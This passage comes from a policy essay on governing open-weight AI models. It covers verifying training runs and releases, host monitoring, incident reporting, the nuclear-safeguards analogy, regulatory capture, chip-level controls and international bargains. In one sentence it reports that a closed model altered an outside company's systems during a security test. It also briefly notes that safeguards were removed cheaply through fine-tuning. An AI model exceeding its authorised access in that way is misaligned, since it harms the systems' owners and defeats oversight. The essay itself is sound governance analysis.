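On-site inspections and satellite images would support these layers. Baker and colleagues treat inspections for hidden sites as a supplement, because a determined cheat could disguise a data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

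Human sources are promising because so many people help to build a frontier model. Published contributor lists have 287 names for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. But a government could limit a secret project to a small, closely watched team, and that team can shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

The technical layers probably need years of work. In a laboratory test, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) found that an external sensor could detect undeclared training of a small model on a single chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going in and out of a cluster, but not a way to find undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues think precise monitoring might require one sensor or network tap per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices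 that both sides trust.

If governments didn't trust any of these monitoring methods, they could switch their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort because it would end the economic benefits of using AI. It could work for a short pause in an emergency, but is unlikely to work as a permanent arrangement.

### Publication and download sites

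A rule that requires tests before publication is much easier to check than a limit on training, because a developer can train a model in secret but an open release is public. If a new frontier model appears on a download site without a test report, every government can see that its developer skipped the test.

Inspectors could also publish the hash of the file they tested, so that anyone who downloads the model can check that it is the same one. This would stop a developer from submitting a safer version than the one it publishes, and it requires no new technology. It wouldn't show whether the test was any good, or stop someone from publishing a stolen model anonymously. If that happened, records from Shavit's scheme might help trace where the weights came from, although later fine-tuning could make the match less clear.

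Download sites offer weaker control over what happens after a model is released. Gomes notes that Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, and that users increasingly publish their own adaptations. A site can track who uploaded a file and how often people download it, and it can remove the file. But it can't use a hash to find modified copies, because changing a single weight changes the hash. It would need a looser way of comparing models, and users could still share copies elsewhere.

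### What hosts can see

Monitoring hosts reveals more about how people use the largest models. Most users of a model as big as Kimi K3 depend on a host, which can log requests, check the identity of its biggest customers and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. Requiring hosts to do this would still let anyone download the weights.

A company that only rents out machines sees less than a model host. It knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but usually not which model they run or what they ask it. Rules would have to allow for this difference. A model host could keep records of suspicious requests for a fixed period, while a machine rental company could keep records of its large customers.

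According to Lawfare, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Many hosts would probably drop the models to avoid that risk, and their customers would move to foreign hosts or their own machines. If companies were liable only for failing to make reasonable checks, more users would stay with hosts that could notice misuse.

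Gomes argues more generally that restrictions push people towards unsupervised use unless they have a supervised alternative. Suppose that 80 of 100 attackers use hosts and 20 run private copies. Stricter checks block 60 of the 80, but half of those 60 then set up private copies. The total falls to 70 attackers, but the number running private copies, which hosts can't monitor, rises from 20 to 50. Host checks can therefore reduce misuse while making the remaining misuse harder to measure.

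### Incidents as evidence about private copies

When people run a model on their own machines, outsiders usually learn of misuse only after it has caused harm. The US state laws require developers to report incidents, but the victim, the security company that investigates and the police are all likely to know more than the developer about an attack that used a private copy.

A useful incident report would identify the model and version, and state whether the attackers had modified it and whether they used a host. Investigators may not be able to establish all of this, and the FBI's findings on Artex did not distinguish private copies from hosted models. Hosts could help by searching their logs for matching requests. If none of the cooperating hosts found any, a private copy would become more likely, though the attackers might have used a host that didn't cooperate.

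Victims of AI incidents may keep quiet because they fear lawsuits or bad publicity. Aviation has a partial solution to this problem. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and others, and removed their names before sharing the lessons. Because NASA doesn't regulate airlines, people have less reason to fear punishment. A neutral body could do the same for AI incidents. A published model couldn't be recalled, but the reports could help defenders decide what to fix and governments decide which abilities to test before the next release.

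### How long size will help

Monitors can find large training runs and watch hosts because frontier models currently need so much hardware. For any given level of ability, this advantage is temporary. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halves every 8.4 months. Over three years, it would fall by a factor of:

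2^(36 ÷ 8.4) ≈ 20

A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would then take about 5 × 10²³. The estimate is uncertain, and its published range implies a fall by a factor of 7 to 110. Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but they would then have to check many more harmless projects. By Shavit's method, a limit 20 times lower would require about 20 times as many inspectors, or more than 9,000 instead of 470.

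The price of using a model is also falling. Gomes cites a 280-fold drop for GPT-3.5-level models between November 2022 and October 2024. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on home computers, where no host can monitor them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that more efficient designs make AI available on more kinds of devices. If consumer hardware catches up with the frontier in six months to a year, as the Epoch AI estimate discussed earlier suggests, most users of a particular ability will depend on hosts for only a short period.

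A limit on computing power may also fail to cover a distilled model, which needs much less training. Removing a model's safeguards can take even less training. Gomes cites researchers who removed them through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with ten examples, for less than 20 cents, a job too small for any chip monitor to detect.

The strongest new models may still need large data centres and expensive servers, even as older abilities spread to cheaper machines. Baker and colleagues therefore see verification as a way to monitor the frontier and give defenders time to prepare. They doubt that it can permanently stop a given ability from spreading.

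### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards are the usual model for this kind of monitoring. Shavit credits them with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries while 33 use nuclear power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists the IAEA's main methods as accounting for nuclear material, on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. Some of the conditions that make these methods work also hold for AI:

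| | Nuclear material | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Few can enrich uranium | Few can make advanced chips |
| Sites | Mostly large plants | Large data centres, for now |
| Amount needed | About 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, by the IAEA's measure | Computing power that falls each year |
| Civil and dangerous uses | Usually need different levels of enrichment, which inspectors can measure | Can share one file |
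| Copying | Impossible | Costs almost nothing |

The IAEA can detect theft of nuclear material because removing it leaves a shortfall in the accounts. The same method works for chips, since a chip in a declared data centre can't also be used in a secret one. It doesn't work for model weights, because copying them leaves the original in place.

In this respect, published weights are more like a bomb design than like uranium. They are easier to use than a bomb design, though, because many people who download a model already own or can rent the machines to run it, whereas a bomb design is of little use without nuclear material. Nuclear safeguards are therefore a good precedent for tracking chips, a partial one for checking training, and almost no precedent for controlling what people do with a released model.

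### Which rules governments could verify

These differences affect what an agreement on open models could sensibly require:

| Rule | Main evidence | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Declare training runs above a high limit | Chip records, inspections, staff reports | Partly now, better with new technology |
| Test a frontier model before publishing it | Test report and publication date | Yes |
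| Publish the same file that passed | Hash of the file | Yes, almost perfectly |
| Make hosts check large customers | Audits and undercover purchases | Yes, if their governments cooperate |
| Keep the safeguards in private copies | None in ordinary use | Almost never |
| Do not use the model for attacks | Incidents and police investigations | Sometimes, after the harm |

Governments can check limits on training and first release far better than limits on use, because fewer organisations are involved and they leave more evidence. Rules on release are the most practical place to start, since governments can verify them without new chips or sensors. But these rules would do nothing about a powerful model that a government or company keeps secret. To find one, monitors would need the same chip records, inspections and informants that they need to monitor training, and they could abuse the sensitive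 information these provide.

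## Keeping the regime from concentrating power itself

If governments built a system for international testing and monitoring, it would need skilled testers, early access to weights, records of large training runs, and the authority to stop a release. Whoever ran it would decide which models the rest of the world could download. Supporters of open release want to keep that kind of power out of a few hands, so this is the strongest objection to evaluation and monitoring, and it applies even if everyone involved means well.

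The largest AI companies could shape the rules to suit themselves. A government could use the tests to hold back foreign rivals, or domestic companies it dislikes. Controls built into chips could let one manufacturer, or the government with authority over it, decide who may use AI at all. Good design can do a lot to limit the companies' influence and a fair amount to keep governments from misusing the tests, but much less to keep chip controls from concentrating power.

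### Rules that suit the largest companies

A thorough safety test costs about the same whoever built the model. A $3 million test would take a tenth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $30 million a year, but less than 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* gives this disparity as one argument against mandatory testing.

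Those companies also have a motive. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. But the laboratories don't all want the same rules. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that broke the rules, while OpenAI endorsed a version without either provision. Simple self-interest doesn't explain Anthropic's choice, because the bill would have cost Anthropic money too.

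The federal government has handled its own review process badly in this respect. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The White House showed the framework to selected technology companies in August. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversation. The framework was still secret in September. More than two dozen groups from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned President Trump that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

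The same framework does favour open developers in one way, through an exemption described in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* objects that Meta could skip the review for Muse Spark 1.2 just by planning to publish its weights, although the closed Muse Spark 1.1 had altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Developers who can't read the framework also have no way to tell how far the exemption extends.

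It would be better to exempt models based on what they can do. A short, publicly funded screening test could clear most models in a few days, and only those above a capability threshold would need the full test. In a May 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation instead recommended choosing which developers to review, as a proxy for frontier models. This is simpler because few companies build frontier models, but it could miss a small company that distils a dangerous model from a larger one.

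A capability threshold protects universities and most start-ups very well. It does less for developers that compete with the leaders on price, because a model good enough to replace Claude or GPT will probably be over the threshold. Fees that rise with revenue would remove most of these developers' cost disadvantage, and applying the same danger limits to closed models would put the leaders through the process too. The leading laboratories would still influence where the threshold is set, because they employ many of the people who understand the tests. A regulator can publish their advice and bar its own staff from joining a laboratory for a year or two, but it will still need that advice.

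### Governments that hold back their rivals

The US order that cut off access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 followed no published criteria, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". China could abuse its powers similarly. The Jamestown Foundation sees Beijing moving towards a tiered system in which developers release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones for domestic use. Officials could use that review to stop dangerous models or to keep a commercial advantage at home.

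In an August letter, five US senators asked the administration for many of the protections a fair system would need, including public standards, notice to the company, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines and a route of appeal (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They also asked how officials will distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable weakness and from an ability that makes a model too dangerous, and whether they will treat developers of comparable models alike. An agency could publish all of this while keeping its test questions secret.

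A deadline stops an agency from blocking a model by never finishing the test, but the regime also needs a rule for what happens when the agency misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework OpenAI proposed, under which the US testing centre, CAISI, would evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if CAISI ran out of time. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. That might be tolerable for a closed model, which the developer can still withdraw. If the agency misses the deadline for an open model, the developer should be allowed to offer it as a hosted service, and the agency should then have a short final period to decide whether the weights can be released.

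Using several testers makes it harder for one government to control the result. The table extends the earlier invented example, in which an honest tester catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. It assumes that a majority decides and that the testers make mistakes independently. In the middle column, one tester always fails a foreign rival, and in the last column, one always passes a company from its own country.

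| Testers | Safe model blocked, with one hostile tester | Dangerous model passed, with one friendly tester |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 100% |
| Three | 19% | 36% |
| Five | 5% | 18% |

Five testers protect well against spite but less well against favouritism. They would also need legal protection, because a tester that a company can sue, or deny access to its next model, isn't very independent. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that people who study flaws in ordinary software can rely on established disclosure rules and legal safeguards, while those who test AI for safety have nothing comparable. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies for such protection.

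Published criteria and appeals work best where courts can overrule the government. Where courts can't, publishing the testers' results still has some value, because if the Chinese or US government blocked a model that four of five testers had passed, it would have trouble presenting this as a safety decision.

Every refusal should also expire, perhaps after six months, unless the testers renew it based on current evidence. The laws that create the system should have an expiry date too, though legislators often renew emergency powers without much thought. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Expiry dates work better on individual decisions because the developer has a direct interest in contesting renewal.

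### Chips and *The Open-Weight Paradox*

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an April 2026 paper by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is the most ambitious attempt to combine open weights with close supervision. Gomes starts with countries that cannot train a frontier model. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. For most countries, downloading someone else's model is one of the few ways to get advanced AI without depending on a foreign service.

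Restricting open weights would therefore make these countries more dependent. Gomes argues that it would also push risky use out of sight, which is the paradox in the title. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Gomes cites chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people get round restrictions, but not that restricting open weights would increase dangerous use, since an employee secretly using a chatbot to write emails is very different from someone planning an attack.

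Gomes would leave the weights open and put the controls in the chips, using a sealed security processor that checks how each chip is used. There would be three rules to begin with:

1. Chips keep signed records of training runs above a set size.
2. The most powerful models run only in approved copies, which the hardware prevents people from duplicating.
3. Chips regularly confirm that they are complying. If one fails to do so, it loses some of its abilities but doesn't shut down at once.

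The second of these rules would restrict how people deploy models, though Gomes writes that none of them would. If a frontier model runs only in approved copies, people can't freely download and run it, so it is no longer open-weight in the ordinary sense. The other two rules are compatible with open release.

Gomes acknowledges the plan's limits. Access restrictions can reduce real risks, especially for extreme capabilities. Older chips would escape the controls for years. Most importantly, the plan uses the concentration of chip manufacturing rather than ending it, and a government could turn the controls against legitimate research, commercial competitors or political opponents. Some people who want the option of halting AI development go further. *The Closing Window* recommends keeping the chip supply chain concentrated, because a few suppliers are easier to control than many. Anyone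 worried about Nvidia's market power would want the supply chain to be less concentrated.

To prevent abuse, Gomes proposes that no single government, company or regulator be able to activate the controls. An order to slow or stop a chip would take effect only if several parties had signed it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. Every order would go into a log that outsiders could audit, the rules would expire unless renewed, and civil society groups would have seats in the oversight body. The verification method would be an open standard, so that any manufacturer could build compatible chips, although each could patent its own design.

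Requiring several signatures helps only if no group of allies holds enough keys to approve an order on its own. If an order needs five of seven keys, and the United States and four close allies hold five, everyone else is as exposed as before. The manufacturer is a harder problem because it could build in a hidden way to bypass the signatures, and its home government could order it to. Open standards would eventually let customers choose another supplier, but nobody can quickly build a rival to TSMC's factories.

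A simpler protection is to leave out the off-switch. Chips that only record large training runs would still give inspectors much of the evidence they need, and governments would have to punish violations with ordinary penalties such as fines and trade restrictions. Enforcement would be slower, but nobody could use the chips to shut down a hospital or a newspaper in another country. The chips might also be easier to sell. Gomes cites a warning that even allies may avoid hardware with a remote off-switch.

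### What countries could get in return for restraint

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, countries that had them promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to pursue disarmament. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty partly modelled on it, notes that India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the nuclear treaty, and North Korea, which left it, still acquired weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers still have their arsenals, so many other countries think only they have kept their side of the bargain.

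An AI version of the nuclear treaty could cause the same resentment. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the criticism that a "club" of advanced states would divide the world into those with the technology and those without. It also cites an argument that the nuclear treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of weapons. The United States and China don't yet see the spread of open-weight models as a shared danger.

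In an AI bargain, countries would promise not to publish models above a danger threshold and to admit testers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes to enforce a similar arrangement by denying the most advanced chips to countries that stay out, but this penalty wouldn't affect a country that already can't buy them. Three kinds of benefit might persuade more countries to join.

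**Guaranteed access to closed models** would be the quickest to provide. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance on a June 2026 workshop, considers an American offer of this kind and finds three obstacles. Many countries don't trust the United States to keep its word. Countries without minerals, energy, data or a large market have little to bargain with. And many care more about jobs and dependence than about the catastrophes the safety commitments would address. After the June suspension, the main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington had a "kill switch".

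**Shared computing** would let countries train and adapt their own models. Konwinski's research commons would be one example. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, but a shared cluster could support much useful research for less. The cluster's location matters because the host country can close it to foreigners, while chips inside a member's own borders are much harder to take back.

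**Delayed release of weights** would give everyone a copy of a closed model some time after its launch. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a domestic version. American laboratories would get the antitrust exemption they want in order to cooperate against security threats and distillation. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests.

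A supplier that promises a country access to a model can withdraw it at any time. If there is a 5% chance each year that a government or company cuts the country off, the chance of losing access within ten years is about 40%. A country that has the weights keeps the model even if the supplier refuses to provide the next one.

This also makes weights risky to trade, because a country that breaks its own promise still keeps them. Releasing models one at a time would help, since each country would have to keep complying to receive the next. Another option is escrow, which software customers already use. A neutral institution would hold a copy of a closed model's weights and give it to a customer government if the supplier cut off access without good cause. But the institution would be a very attractive target for thieves, and the supplier's government might forbid the deposit.

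If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, a promise to release closed models' weights after a year offers countries nothing, because they could already download comparable open models by then. The promise would be valuable only if Chinese developers joined the regime and also held back their most dangerous models. Until then, it is probably better to offer countries computing power.

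### One model, four choices

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that is three months behind the best closed ones. It scores too high for the exemption, so three independent testers examine it, both before and after hostile fine-tuning. All three pass it on hacking. On biology, one passes it, one fails it and one can't tell.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company decides whether to release a model's weights. Before publishing its Inkling models, the company had four outside organisations test them, and it fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. For stronger models it proposes stages: early access for defenders, hosted fine-tuning for vetted users, monitored access for the public, and finally release of the weights if the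 evidence supports it. The main difficulty is deciding how uncertainty should affect the move from one stage to the next, which the company has not yet done.

| Choice | Who gains power | Who carries the risk | What remains reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | Users with their own machines, hosts, rival developers | The public in every country | Access through cooperative hosts |
| Release after three months for defenders | The developer and chosen defenders at first, then the same people as above | The public, three months later | Everything until release, then only hosted access |
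| Release without the virology | Users and hosts, but the developer controls the full model | The public if the removal fails | The developer can add virology later, but can't recall the rest |
| Hosted access only | The developer and its home government | Customers who could lose access, and the public if safeguards fail or someone steals the weights | Almost everything except harm already done |

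Immediate release spreads power the most, but it imposes a biological risk on people who had no part in the decision, many of whom will never use the model.

A three-month head start for defenders is a poor match for this model, which has already passed on hacking, because so short a delay does little against a pandemic. The delay is more useful as time to find out whether the danger is real. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is over the biological threshold, and a laboratory trial would catch 80% of such models and wrongly fail 10% of the others. Out of 100 similar cases:

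| | Release now | Release if the trial finds no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models published | 20 | 4 |
| Safe models published at once | 80 | 0 |
| Safe models published three months late | 0 | 72 |
| Safe models held back longer | 0 | 8 |

The trial prevents 16 irreversible mistakes but causes 80 delays. That is worthwhile if a mistake could contribute to a pandemic, but not if the threshold is so low that crossing it hardly matters. A real trial might also be less accurate, since the one in 2025 was too small to support firm conclusions.

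Removing the virology knowledge would be the best choice if the developer had trained the model in separable parts. Most users would get nearly everything they wanted straight away. The testers would have to retest the reduced model, with search tools and after fine-tuning on biology texts. Since the developer would keep control of the full version, the rules should require it to give qualified scientists access on published terms.

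If the developer hadn't trained the model this way, the combined design would favor three months of hosted access, including hosted fine-tuning, while the testers run the trial. Researchers and businesses could adapt the model to their own work, and the developer could still stop anyone who misused it. The developer and its government would hold more power during that period, so the restriction needs an expiry date. If the trial finds no danger, the developer publishes the weights, which would by then be about six months behind the frontier.

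The trial could also leave the testers as uncertain as before. One rule for that case would make the developer wait until it could show that the model was safe, which might never happen. Another would let the developer release the weights unless the testers produced evidence of danger, which accepts some chance of a disaster. Scientists can estimate that chance, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it the public should bear. Governments should choose the rule before anyone submits a model, when they don't yet know whose company it will favour.
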